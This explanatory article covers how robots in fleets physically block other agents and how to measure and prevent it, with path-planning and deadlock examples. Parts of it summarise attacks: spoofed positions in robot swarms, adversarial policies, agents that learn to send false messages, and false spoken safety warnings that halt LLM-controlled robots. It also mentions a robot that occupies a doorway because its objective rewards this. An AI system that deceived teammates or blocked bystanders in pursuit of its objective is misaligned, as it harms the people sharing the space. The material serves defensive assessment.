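# How Multi-Robot Systems Physically Obstruct Other Agents, and How to Prevent It

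## What physical obstruction by robots is, and how it differs from false information

A robot physically obstructs another agent when the robot's body, or an object it has moved, keeps that agent from reaching or passing through a place. An agent is anything that needs the space, including people on foot, vehicles and other robots. For example, a robot standing in the only doorway of a hospital storeroom keeps everyone from entering or leaving until it moves, even though it has hit nobody and sent no false messages.

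Physical obstruction becomes a bigger problem as more robots share a floor. A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work towards a common goal, usually moving independently and coordinating by radio. Warehouses are an important commercial setting for these systems. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites the grocery company Ocado, whose warehouse robots can travel at 8 metres per second and have cut the longest wait for an order from over three hours to less than 15 minutes. A robot that stops on such a busy floor will soon be in another robot's way.

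The storeroom doorway is a chokepoint, a place that, when occupied, cuts off or greatly lengthens every route between two areas. If the storeroom had a second door ten metres along the wall, the robot in the doorway would be only a nuisance. If the second door were at the far end of the building, the first would still be a chokepoint because the detour would be so long.

If a second robot is trying to leave the room while the first tries to enter, and each waits for the other to move, the two are in deadlock. The standstill can last indefinitely even though both robots work perfectly. A nurse who needs something from the storeroom is a bystander, meaning that she shares the space with the robot but the robot is not serving her.

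If the robot instead stopped because its operator's server went down, the operator's other robots have probably stopped too, wherever they were. This is a fleet-wide stoppage, in which many of one operator's robots stop at about the same time from a shared cause, as driverless cars did in Wuhan. If the robot is standing in the doorway because an attacker controls it, but it still appears to its team to be a legitimate member, it is a compromised robot.

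### Four causes

The robot may be in the doorway for any of four broad reasons, but someone looking from the corridor sees the same thing in each case and usually cannot tell which reason applies.

- **The robots fail to coordinate.** Each one does what its designers intended, and the combination jams. The deadlock at the storeroom is an example.
- **A robot breaks down.** Its battery runs flat, it loses its connection, or its software cannot work out how to proceed and stops.
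- **The task rewards occupying the space.** A robot whose only measure of success is a quick start on the next delivery may wait in the doorway because the doorway is the closest spot to the next job. Nobody told it to keep people out. Nobody gave it a reason to let them through either.
- **Someone intends the blockage.** That person might send a compromised robot away from its assigned route and into a forbidden place, the plan-deviation attack that *HoLA Robots* (2023) addresses. They might bring a hostile robot of their own, or trick an honest one into stopping.

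Dividing obstructions by cause is useful mainly because the remedies differ. Replacing a flat battery, for example, doesn't correct poor route planning or a badly written objective. Several causes can also combine in one incident, as when a robot breaks down in an aisle, the others reroute, and two of them meet head-on in the only corridor left. Whether a blockage is intentional has little bearing on how bad it is, because a hijacked robot and a robot with a flat battery block the same routes if they stand in the same place.

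### Five differences from false information

Research on robot security tends to focus on attacks on information. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers about attacks on machines that act in the physical world and defences against them. Its summary table of threats lists misread traffic signs, jammed sensors, hidden triggers and corrupted memories, but has no row for a robot that simply stands in the way.

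False information within a robot team commonly takes the form of false positions, faked identities or altered messages. Gandhi and colleagues surveyed 34 published protocols for robot teams and found variants of one weakness in all of them: the group acts on reports from individual robots, which the other robots often have no good way to verify. One possible consequence they list for warehouses is that compromised robots block other robots' paths. An attacker may therefore use both false information and physical obstruction, but the differences between them determine which safeguards work.

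**What the victim loses.** A victim of false information loses an accurate picture of the world, but its path stays physically open. Gandhi and colleagues simulated 25 robots crossing a square 100 metres on a side towards a shared destination. Each robot followed a standard flocking rule that steered it towards the destination and away from nearby robots and obstacles, and it learned its neighbours' positions by radio. After 15 seconds, an attacker took over one robot and used it to broadcast false positions in other robots' names. The honest robots stayed away from the destination to avoid machines that were not there, although nothing physically blocked their way. At the storeroom door, everyone has accurate information, but the way through is blocked.

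Authentication checks that a message comes from the robot listed as its sender and that nobody changed it on the way. It directly counters altered messages and spoofing, in which one robot transmits under several false identities. REACT Lab's *Resilience in Multi-Robot Coordination* describes a physical check added by Harvard's robotics researchers, who use the Wi-Fi signal itself as a sensor to validate what robots send. Robots also pool their neighbours' observations to decide sooner which robots to trust.

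Authentication is less effective against a genuine team member that sends false reports. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers whose broadcast positions are authentic but who report objects that do not exist and leave out objects that do.

Authentication does little to prevent obstruction. The robot in the doorway can send correctly signed messages giving its real name, its real position and the fact that it has stopped. This helps the dispatcher locate the blockage, but the nurse still cannot get in. An authentic position can reveal a robot that should not be there, but a robot with a good reason to be in the doorway blocks it just as much.

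A team can ignore a report it distrusts, and Wang and colleagues' defence against false information relies on this. If one robot reports an object at a spot that two others have in view, and those two report nothing there, the contradiction counts against both the object and the robot that reported it. Agreement counts in their favour. A learned model combines these agreements and contradictions at each moment, and the results update a running estimate of trust. In a simulated warehouse with many blocked sightlines, 97.3% of the objects that the system accepted were real, and it accepted 85.0% of the real ones, so it also discarded some true reports.

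A robot can't discount a solid object the way it can discount false information. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) tested obstacles positioned using only the geometry of a robot arm's movements, without access to the arm's control software. One obstacle reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, to 0.340, and five reduced it to zero. Classical planners, which search explicitly for a clear path, were also vulnerable. The paper attributes this to the physical limits that both kinds of controller share. The tests used obstacles around an arm, not robots in a corridor, but the explanation seems to apply there too, since a robot that ignores a machine in a doorway will drive into it.

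In the flocking simulation, disabling the attacking robot ended the attack because the robot stopped sending false positions. Gandhi and colleagues' defence requires every robot to keep passing audits by its neighbours, and a small trusted chip puts a robot into a safe mode if it fails to collect enough passes. The compromised robot began failing audits immediately, the chip disabled it, and the other robots finished in roughly the same formation as they had without an attack.

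At the storeroom, the same defence might not clear the doorway. The safe mode that Gandhi and colleagues describe can be anything from a simpler controller to a kill switch that disconnects the robot from its motors. A robot running a simpler controller might still drive itself aside, but a kill switch ends the attacker's control and leaves the disabled robot blocking the doorway. A cart that the robot pushed into the gap before the shutdown stays there as well.

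Older fault-tolerance methods for computer networks are considered successful if the other machines ignore the faulty one. Gandhi and colleagues reject that standard for robots because a robot can do damage with its motors even when the others ignore it. They instead guarantee a limit on how long a compromised robot can keep misbehaving. This helps against a robot that rams shelves or moves from door to door, but it doesn't limit how long the robot's body stays where it stopped.

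False information spreads through the robots' communication network. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots that run on large AI models, one compromised robot or falsified message can spread failures through a fleet, disrupting task assignment, shared maps and collision avoidance. In a simulation of 125 robots, 10 of them compromised, Gandhi and colleagues found that even honest robots that had no radio contact with a compromised one went wrong, because they were reacting to neighbours that did have contact. To limit this spread, researchers at REACT Lab look for the parts of a communication network where malicious information could spread fastest and reinforce them.

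A blockage spreads along routes as robots queue behind the first one that stops, until the queue reaches the next junction and blocks that too. It usually spreads more slowly and less widely than a false message. But it also affects people and robots outside the fleet's network, such as a nurse, an ambulance driver or another company's robot. Securing the fleet's communications does not protect them from being blocked.

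### Adversarial policies: winning without getting in the way

The well-known experiments in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) resemble obstruction at first but show something else. They used simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. In this field, a policy is the learned rule that determines a robot's next action from what it observes.

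In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails to reach it. Each robot receives the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Another research group had already trained the players for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which each player practises against earlier versions of its opponent.

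Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the runner. Its only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. The training procedure could sample the runner's actions but had no access to the inside of its network.

The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the new one stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The new blocker dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over. Gleave (2020) confirms in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the work, that this blocker never touched the runner.

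To find out why it worked, the researchers "masked" the runner, replacing its readings of the opponent's position with a fixed value from a typical start of the game so that the runner couldn't see what the opponent was doing. They also ran games against an opponent that made no movements of its own.

| Opponent | Games the opponent won, runner sees it | Games the opponent won, runner masked |
|---|---|---|
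| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | about 1% |
| Lifeless body | under 1% | no figure |

In the first row, the runner does worse when it cannot see the blocker, as one would expect when a blocker physically gets in the way. In the second row, the runner does better when it cannot see the adversarial blocker, winning 99% of its games. If the adversarial blocker's body on the ground had been closing off the path, losing sight of it could not have helped the runner.

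The third row rules out two other explanations. A motionless opponent did not stop the runner, so the arena evidently left enough room to get past. (In a doorway, a motionless opponent would presumably have won nearly every time.) Strange behavior alone was not enough either. An opponent that moved at random also won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, though the random and motionless opponents each won between 30% and 50% of games in a penalty-kick game.

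The remaining explanation is that the blocker works through what the runner observes. The runner's network takes the blocker's posture as input, and the blocker had learned postures that made the network send bad commands to the runner's legs. Gleave and colleagues found that activity inside the victim's network was far from the pattern that normal opponents produce. They also compared two versions of a sumo game. Adversaries did much better in the humanoid version, where their joint positions gave them 24 numbers to vary, than in the four-legged version, where they had 15. The robots' bodies also differed between versions, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits an attack that works through what the victim sees.

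So the attacker influenced the runner through information, even though it had no access to any message or sensor. Everything the runner observed was true, because an opponent really was lying on the ground in that position. "False data" is therefore a slightly narrow name for the alternative to physical obstruction, and the better test is whether the effect works through the victim's perception. Blinding the victim removes an effect of that kind, but makes things worse when a body is filling the space.

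In the defence experiments, Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, and the adversary's win rate dropped to around 10%. They then repeated the attack against the improved runner. The new blockers won at least as often as the first had, but they did it by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Confusing postures mostly no longer worked, so the blockers had learned to interfere physically instead. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign about the defence, and it probably is, but it is less reassuring for someone concerned about robots physically blocking a doorway.

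These results are old and come from simulations of small networks that received exact joint positions. Work on newer systems suggests that one object can act in both ways at once. *Occluding the Solution Space* reports that learned policies for robot arms often failed in stages near an obstacle. The arm slowed and hesitated, drifted into contact, and then oscillated or got stuck. The obstacle reduced the arm's room to move, and it also seems to have disrupted the policy, which had no explicit way of reasoning about which movements were still possible.

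### Learned attacks on a team's messages

Other attacks also work through the victim's inputs but do not use the attacker's body. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a self-interested agent shared a communication channel with a cooperative team in simulated area-coverage and path-planning tasks, and it learned to send the others false messages. The researchers translated the learned messages into readable form and found that only the cooperative agents' messages were truthful. The self-interested agent's messages affected the cooperative agents' estimates of how much of the area the team had covered.

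After further training with the self-interested agent present, the cooperative agents no longer lost performance to its messages, and the self-interested agent did significantly worse than before. A later paper, *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023), used a coverage task to test a defence that operates while the team is running.

*Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, a 2023 conference paper by Wu, Ye and colleagues, describes an attacker that changes messages in transit between robots. The attacker learned from recordings of the team's observations, messages and actions, without practising on the live team. On physical robots, over three tasks, it cut the team's reward by an average of 201% relative to an attacker that flipped the same number of bits at random. Robots went to the wrong places, although the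 right ones were not blocked.

In a simulated pursuit task where the robots could also see their target at close range, random flips had almost no effect, however many there were. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the robots not relying on messages alone. Carefully chosen flips still did harm, so a robot's own sensors protect it only partially against false information. Better sensors give no such protection against a blocked door, because a robot that sees the obstruction more clearly still cannot get past it.

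The same robot can also attack through both its messages and its physical actions. *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members learn partly from rewards that they send each other. A hostile member can tamper with those reward signals or choose its own actions to spoil the task. The simplest such action is to do nothing. In the paper's Escape Room task, a door opens only while enough robots pull a lever. With two robots, one has to pull while the other leaves, so a single idle robot keeps the team stuck. With four robots, two of which must pull, the rest can make up for an idle one.

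The idle robot sends no false message, and switching it off would leave the two-robot team just as stuck. Strictly, this is not physical obstruction, because the team lacks a robot's help and nothing is blocking its way. The protection is similar, though. A spare robot can help with the lever when another robot is idle, much as a second door gives access to the storeroom when the first is blocked.

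### False messages that cause real blockages

The flocking attack described earlier would be a mixed case of false information and physical obstruction if it happened in a hospital corridor. In an open arena, robots that hold back from a destination because of false positions don't block anyone. In a corridor, they would form a queue that blocked a porter with a trolley, even though the porter never received the false information.

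A false message can lead to a blockage even more directly. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) concerns robots that take spoken input and use a language model to decide what to do. A false safety warning in ordinary words can make such a robot stop and stay where it is. The robot is neither broken nor under anyone else's control, but a person in the corridor can't tell it from one that has broken down.

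Some attacks are designed to combine compromised communication with physical interference. In *Securing Mobile Robotic Networks Against Replacement Attack*, Li, He and colleagues consider an outside robot that does both at the same time to a member of a moving formation and takes its place. Checking messages alone doesn't address the physical interference, so their defence also uses how close together the robots in the formation should be.

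A robot's physical presence can also change how another robot behaves. In *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) showed in simulation that an outside robot could steer another off its course simply by being an obstacle. The attacker needed no access to the victim's network or software. It watched how the victim avoided obstacles and learned to predict its reactions. The study assumed that the attacker was faster than its victim and observed it without error, and these assumptions favour the attacker. Even so, such an attack is difficult to defend against, because the victim is responding to a real object and would risk a collision by ignoring it.

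When a case mixes false information with physical obstruction, an operator can correct the false message and then check whether the robots clear the path. If they do, the problem was false information, and the remaining job is to find its source. If a robot stays where it is, perhaps because it needs a restart that nobody nearby is authorized to perform, correcting the message has dealt with the cause, but someone still has to move the robot.

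## Measuring what a blockage costs others

How much a stopped robot hinders others depends mostly on where it stops and who needs to get past. An assessor can learn a good deal about both from a floor plan before any robot arrives. The assessor first lists everyone who needs to reach each place, including other companies' robots and people who come rarely but urgently, such as a fire crew. The assessor then maps the routes each of them can use and looks for chokepoints before deciding what to measure.

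### Finding the chokepoints

Suppose a hospital floor has a lift lobby, a ward, and a storeroom that opens only off the ward. Two corridors connect the lobby to the ward. The north corridor is 30 metres long, and the south corridor is 120 metres long and has three steps. The assessor draws each area as a point and each passage as a line between two points. A minimum cut between two points is the smallest set of lines whose removal leaves no route from one to the other.

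| Trip | Minimum cut | If the north corridor closes |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby to ward, on foot | 2 passages (both corridors) | 90 m further to walk |
| Lobby to ward, in a bed or wheelchair | 1 passage (north corridor) | No route left |
| Lobby to storeroom, on foot | 1 passage (storeroom door) | 90 m further to walk |
| Lobby to storeroom, with a trolley | 1 passage (north corridor or storeroom door) | No route left |

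Beds, wheelchairs and trolleys cannot use the steps, so their map has no south corridor. One robot can cut them off from a ward that everyone else can still reach, so each kind of user needs a separate map. The maps may also change at night if staff lock some doors.

Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the size of a minimum cut equals the largest number of routes that share no passage. If the assessor can trace two such routes for a trip, no single closed passage can block the trip.

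Minimum cuts don't account for the length of detours. If the south corridor were 900 metres long, the north corridor would be a chokepoint even for people on foot, although their minimum cut would still be two. To find such cases, the assessor can close each passage on the map in turn and calculate the shortest remaining route for every trip.

Whether a stopped robot blocks a corridor also depends on the corridor's width and on who or what needs to pass. Suppose the north corridor is 2.4 metres wide and the robots are 0.7 metres wide. A robot that stops in the middle leaves 0.85 metres on each side, which is enough for a person but too little for a bed one metre wide. Two robots side by side can leave three gaps of about 33 centimetres, too narrow for anyone to pass. If the assessor labels each passage with the number of robots needed to close it, the minimum cut is the smallest number of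 robots that can cut off a trip.

### Choosing what to measure

The obvious measure is added travel time, which is how much longer a trip takes than it would with no robot there. The assessor should also count the places cut off, because a trip that nobody can complete has no travel time. Clearance time, from the start of the blockage until the way is open again, is the longest that people trying to reach those places would have to wait. The assessor should record separately what happens to people who cannot detour, since an average can easily hide them.

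Suppose a robot blocks the north corridor for 20 minutes. Thirty people on foot detour through the south corridor, which delays each of them by about 75 seconds. A patient in a bed arrives two minutes after the robot stops and has to wait until the corridor clears. The average delay for the 31 people is only 1.8 minutes, even though the patient waits 18 minutes.

Clearing the corridor faster would do little for any one walker, who loses 75 seconds whether it reopens after 20 minutes or an hour. The patient's delay, however, depends almost entirely on clearance time. An 18-minute delay is far more harmful during a cardiac arrest than before a routine scan, so the record should include the urgency of the trip as well as the minutes lost. Lost options can also be measured in bits using empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine its future states.

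### What the evaluation guidelines cover

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) set out to give common standards to social robot navigation, the study of robots that move among people. Their definition of social navigation would rule out most obstruction, because it requires a robot to reach its goals without degrading the experience of the agents around it. Their principle of politeness extends to other robots, so a polite robot does not keep other robots from their tasks. In their test scenario where a person and a robot meet at a narrow doorway, the ideal outcome is "No collision / obstruction".

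The measures they recommend don't fully match that ambition. Several of the 19 in their table measure the robot's own lack of progress, such as time spent stalled or the number of times it fails to get closer to its goal. Others measure collisions and how close the robot comes to people. Only aggregated time includes how long other agents take to reach their goals. A robot sent to stand in the middle of a doorway could therefore score perfectly on success, collisions and travel time while keeping everyone else out.

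*Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) defines aggregated time as the total time that all cooperative agents take to reach their goals. Like an average, this total can hide one very long wait among many normal trips. It also leaves out anyone the tester did not count as cooperative. *SocNavBench* (2021), an older test framework, has a category called pedestrian disruption, but the measures in that category mainly concern safety.

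*RESONATE* (2026) describes the choice of measures as an open research problem, and its benchmark uses ten, four for the robot's efficiency and six for its social behaviour. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) follows the 2023 guidelines but computes its social measures only over runs in which the robot reached its goal. It reports collisions and timeouts separately, on the grounds that they would otherwise dominate the comfort scores. This is reasonable for a study of comfort, but it excludes the runs most relevant to obstruction, because a robot that ran out of time may have spent that time in someone's way.

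*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) uses a measure closer to what an assessor needs, the number of goals per second that each person reaches in a tight space. It also reports this figure for the robot and averages the two into a team score. The team score can be misleading because a robot can raise it by gaining more than the person loses.

*PopNavShift*, a simulation study by Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), provides the most direct measure of obstruction. It ran each encounter with and without the robot and calculated the difference in each pedestrian's travel time. It reported the mean of these delays and the mean of the worst tenth. In the hospital example, the worst tenth of the 31 people is the patient and three walkers, whose mean delay is 5.4 minutes. This is more informative than the overall mean of 1.8 minutes but well below the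 longest wait of 18 minutes, so it makes sense to report the longest wait as well.

Tan and colleagues compared three robot controllers. One swerved only when a conflict was imminent, one pulled aside early and waited, and one shared the adjustment with the pedestrian. The researchers then put the same simulated pedestrians under time pressure and checked how often this reversed the ranking of any two controllers.

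| Basis of the ranking | Rankings that flipped |
|---|---|
| Robot's travel time | 8.6% |
| Mean pedestrian delay | 22.4% |
| Mean of the worst tenth of delays | 23.9% |

A developer who measured only the robot's travel time would miss most of this change. The effect on pedestrians also varied more in tight spaces, where obstruction is most likely. However, the pedestrians were artificial. A language model answered questions as 600 invented people, and fixed rules turned the answers into walking behaviour that was not fitted to real people's movements. The percentages are best treated as a reason to test with several kinds of pedestrian.

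The subtraction works only for pedestrians who finish both runs. Nearly all of them did in this study, so leaving out the rest probably changed the gap little. But if a robot blocked the only door, the subtraction would leave out everyone who was shut out, which is the reason to keep a separate count of places that are cut off.

### A road on which cars stop at random

The measures described so far suit one robot and a few people. When many vehicles stop at once, the effect on others depends on whether enough of them line up across a road to block it. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how likely that is in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*. They considered a mass hacking, but the geometry is the same if a software fault stops the cars.

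The study first simulated traffic on a three-lane road, stopping a random share of the cars and letting the rest drive round them where they could. All traffic halted in about 85% of the runs, but this is not a forecast for a typical incident, because the runs went as far as stopping every car. Whether traffic halted depended on the density of stopped cars and hardly at all on the number of other cars.

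An ordinary jam behind a breakdown builds up slowly and gets worse as more traffic arrives. Vivek and colleagues concluded that the simulated roads had instead closed through percolation, the physics term for scattered obstacles joining into a barrier across a whole system. The road closes as soon as the cars stop, if at least one car in each lane is close enough to its neighbour in the next lane.

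Vivek and colleagues' formula describes a road of length L with k lanes, each with d stopped cars per kilometre. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes close both lanes if their centres are less than a distance s apart along the road, because no third car can then steer between them. The team set s at 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic.

If each car is equally likely to have stopped anywhere along its lane, the chance that a given pair is this close is (s/L) · (2 − s/L). A barrier across k lanes needs k − 1 such pairs in a row, so the chance is raised to the power k − 1. There are (L·d)^k ways to pick one stopped car from each lane, and the road closes if any of these combinations forms a barrier. The probability is therefore:

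P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(k−1) · (2 − s/L)^(k−1)]^((L·d)^k)

On a one-kilometre road with six stopped cars per lane, the chance for a single pair is about 0.028 (0.014 × 1.986). The number of lanes makes a large difference.

| Lanes | Stopped cars on the road | Ways to pick one per lane | Chance that the road closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Certain |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | About 0.64 |
| 3 | 18 | 216 | About 0.15 |

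Vivek and colleagues put the two-lane figure at about 60%, and note that six cars per kilometre per lane is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. A wider road is less likely to be blocked, even though it has more stopped cars, because more of them have to line up across it.

The formula treats the combinations as independent, although many of them share a car. This seems to cause little error, since the predictions closely matched the simulations, and matched again when the researchers picked cars at random from recorded positions of real US traffic.

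The formula needs more caution on one-lane streets, where it makes closure certain at any density above zero, even if the street is so short that it usually has no stopped car on it. With one stopped car per kilometre, a 100-metre lane would have a stopped car on it only about 10% of the time. Many warehouse aisles are one robot wide, so for these an assessor should estimate the chance that at least one robot stops in the aisle instead of using the formula.

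### Manhattan, and where fleets really are

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. For each density of stopped cars, they closed streets at random, each with the probability the formula gave for its length and number of lanes, and checked which intersections drivers could still reach from one another.

Only small pieces of the road network broke away at densities up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, and almost every intersection still had a route to a hospital and a fire station. At about 13, the network split so that the second-largest connected piece was comparable in size to the largest, and access to emergency services fell steeply. Beyond 20, almost every road was blocked. The critical density of 13 is about a tenth of the cars that Manhattan's streets can hold, or about 30% of those on the road in medium traffic.

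With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95% of the streets stayed open and there was little effect across the city. But the city-wide average can hide severe local blockages. In one random run, 2,500 stopped cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The 2,500 figure also doesn't account for slower traffic on streets that remain open. In a separate simulation on a Manhattan-like grid, traffic slowed down well before the streets were cut off.

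Driverless taxi fleets are now large enough to make the comparison worthwhile. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 US cities, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) cites Bloomberg's breakdown by city, which lists more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. No city in that breakdown has as many as 2,500.

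The gap is wider per square mile. Manhattan covers about 23 square miles, so 2,500 cars there means more than 100 per square mile. Waymo's San Francisco cars serve over 330 square miles, or roughly four per square mile. The company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. If the San Francisco area kept its present share of just under a third, it would have about 6,000, still fewer than 20 per square mile. On these figures, a stoppage of one company's taxis is very unlikely to break up a whole city the way the model describes.

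That reassurance holds only if the cars are spread out, but taxis gather at stations, stadiums, charging depots and busy restaurant streets. Suppose 20 cars stop on ten two-lane streets, each a kilometre long. With one car in each lane of each street, the formula gives about a 25% chance that at least one street closes. With all 20 on the same street, ten to a lane, the chance that it closes is about 94%. Bunching raises the risk because, at low densities on a two-lane road, doubling the number of stopped cars roughly quadruples the chance of a closure.

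Clustering can also reduce the obstruction. Twenty taxis queued along one lane leave the other lane free, whereas the formula is based on cars scattered over both. Whether clustering helps or hurts depends on the place, so a general formula can't predict it. An operator can instead use its records of where its cars were at every minute. It can take the positions from a Friday evening or the end of a football match, simulate all the cars stopping, and see which streets close and who loses access. If one of those streets leads to the only bridge, even a few dozen cars may cause serious disruption.

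### How much testing is enough

Maps and models show how a blockage would affect others, but measuring how often blockages happen requires testing, and rare events require many tests. If the true chance of a blockage is p per trip, the chance of n independent trips without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trips without a blockage, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

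Showing that the blockage rate is below 1 in 100,000 trips takes about 300,000 trips without a blockage. A single blockage during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 trips. A hospital whose robots make 200 deliveries a day would need more than four years to complete 300,000 trips, and the software would surely change several times in that period. Any change that affects how the robots move or stop weakens the case for counting the earlier trips.

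A large taxi fleet can collect the trips in days. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, says that by early 2026 the company was reporting 500,000 paid rides a week across ten US cities. At that volume, even a rate of 1 blockage per 100,000 rides means five blockages a week. Whether five is acceptable depends on where they happen and how long they last, so a pass mark for the rate alone is a poor measure of the harm.

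All of this assumes that trips are independent, but in a fleet-wide stoppage they are not. A fleet might make 500,000 trips a week and have a fault that stops 1,000 of its cars on one day each year. Averaged over the year, this is about 1 blockage in 26,000 trips, nearly four times the limit of 1 in 100,000. Yet a test of 300,000 trips takes only a little over four days, so it has about a 1% chance of including the bad day. If nothing else goes wrong, the fleet would pass about 99% of the time.

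More trips in the same week would hardly help measure shared failures, because every car on the road that week depends on the same servers. The tester has to count time instead of trips. By the same arithmetic, a year without a fleet-wide stoppage shows only that the rate is probably below three a year. Showing that the rate is probably below one in ten years would take 30 years without a stoppage.

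Assessors can look for shared failures without waiting for one to happen. They can list everything that many robots depend on, such as a server, a mobile network, a map update or a remote assistance centre, and switch each off in a controlled trial to see where the robots stop. They can also work out how many robots a single failure could affect. Vivek and colleagues estimated that if a city's connected cars ran on 20 separate networks, each serving 5% of them, a successful attack on any one network would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city. This estimate holds only if the networks are separate, because a faulty update installed on all 20 on the same night would make them fail together.

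## Preventing robots from blocking one another

Deadlocks like the one at the storeroom door also occur inside computers, when programs block each other from using shared memory or printers. In 1971, Edward Coffman and colleagues identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) applies these conditions to transport robots that compete for floor space in warehouses and factories.

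| Condition | On a robot floor | A way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only one robot fits on a stretch of floor | Widen the aisle so that two fit |
| Holding while waiting | A robot keeps its spot while it waits for the next one | Let a robot enter only when its whole way through is free |
| No forced release | Nobody makes a waiting robot give up its spot | Order one robot to back up |
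| Circular waiting | Each robot in a ring waits for the next | Make aisles one-way |

Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock. The second condition is harder to remove for robots than for programs, because a program can release all its memory but a robot always takes up space. Where robots are allowed to wait is therefore very important.

### Two robots in a one-lane corridor

Suppose a corridor is one robot wide and seven squares long, with a passing bay beside square 4. Robot A has to get from square 1 to square 7, and robot B from square 7 to square 1. Each can move one square per step, and only into a square that was empty at the previous step.

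After two steps, A is on square 3 and B is on square 5. At step 3, A moves to square 4 and B waits. Each robot now needs the square the other occupies. All four conditions hold, so the robots are deadlocked, even though the bay beside A is empty.

If the designer adds a rule that a blocked robot backs up two squares and tries again, A returns to square 2 and B to square 7. Both then have a clear square ahead, so they advance, and two steps later they are back on squares 4 and 5. They would repeat these four steps indefinitely. This is livelock, in which robots keep moving to avoid one another but make no progress.

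A different rule solves the problem: the robot beside the bay pulls in.

| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
| 4 | Bay | Square 5 |
| 5 | Bay | Square 4 |
| 6 | Bay | Square 3 |
| 7 | Square 4 | Square 2 |
| 8 | Square 5 | Square 1 (arrives) |
| 10 | Square 7 (arrives) | Square 1 |

Each robot would have needed six steps in an empty corridor, so A arrives four steps late and B two steps late. Backing up failed because both robots did it at the same time, and the rule avoids this by giving them different instructions.

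### Planning all the routes together

A central planner could have found this solution before either robot moved. Multi-agent path finding means computing routes for several agents so that no two occupy the same place at the same time. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version, in which the floor is a network of places and, at each time step, every agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring place. A plan is valid if it contains no conflicts.

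Planners differ in what they count as a conflict. They generally forbid two robots from being in the same place at once, and most forbid two robots from swapping places. Some also forbid a robot from entering a place in the same step that another robot leaves it, as in the corridor example.

Planners usually compare valid plans by when the last robot arrives (10 steps in the corridor) or by the sum of all the robots' arrival times (10 + 8 = 18). Like most of the navigation measures discussed earlier, neither includes delays to anyone else, so operators who need a doorway kept clear must add that as a separate requirement.

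An assessor should also check what the planner assumes about robots that have arrived. Stern and colleagues list two common assumptions: the robot stays at its destination and blocks that spot, or it disappears. The second is reasonable if robots drive off the floor on arrival, but if they park at their destinations, the planner will route other robots through them.

Finding the best plan can take a lot of computing. A robot on a grid has up to five options at each step, so ten robots can have almost ten million combinations of moves (5^10). *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Ren, Ewing and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It also notes that cases vary widely in difficulty, so good results on one floor are weak evidence about another.

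Many fleets use prioritised planning, in which the planner routes one robot at a time and each new route avoids the earlier ones. *From Theory to Practice*, a 2025 work on multi-robot path planning, describes this as one of the most widely used approaches but prone to deadlock in dense spaces.

In the corridor, for example, a planner that routes B first sends it straight through at full speed, so B reaches square 4 at step 3. A can't reach that square any earlier, so it can't get to the bay and has nowhere else to go. Planning A first fails in the same way. A solution exists, but the planner misses it in both orders because it routes the first robot without making it slow down for the other.

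### When robots run late

Real robots don't move in exact steps. If the planner let B enter square 4 in the same step that A left it, the total time in the corridor would fall from 18 steps to 15. But if A were one step late, both robots could end up on square 4. The slower plan includes a buffer against this. Stern and colleagues call a plan k-robust if any robot can run up to k steps late without causing a conflict.

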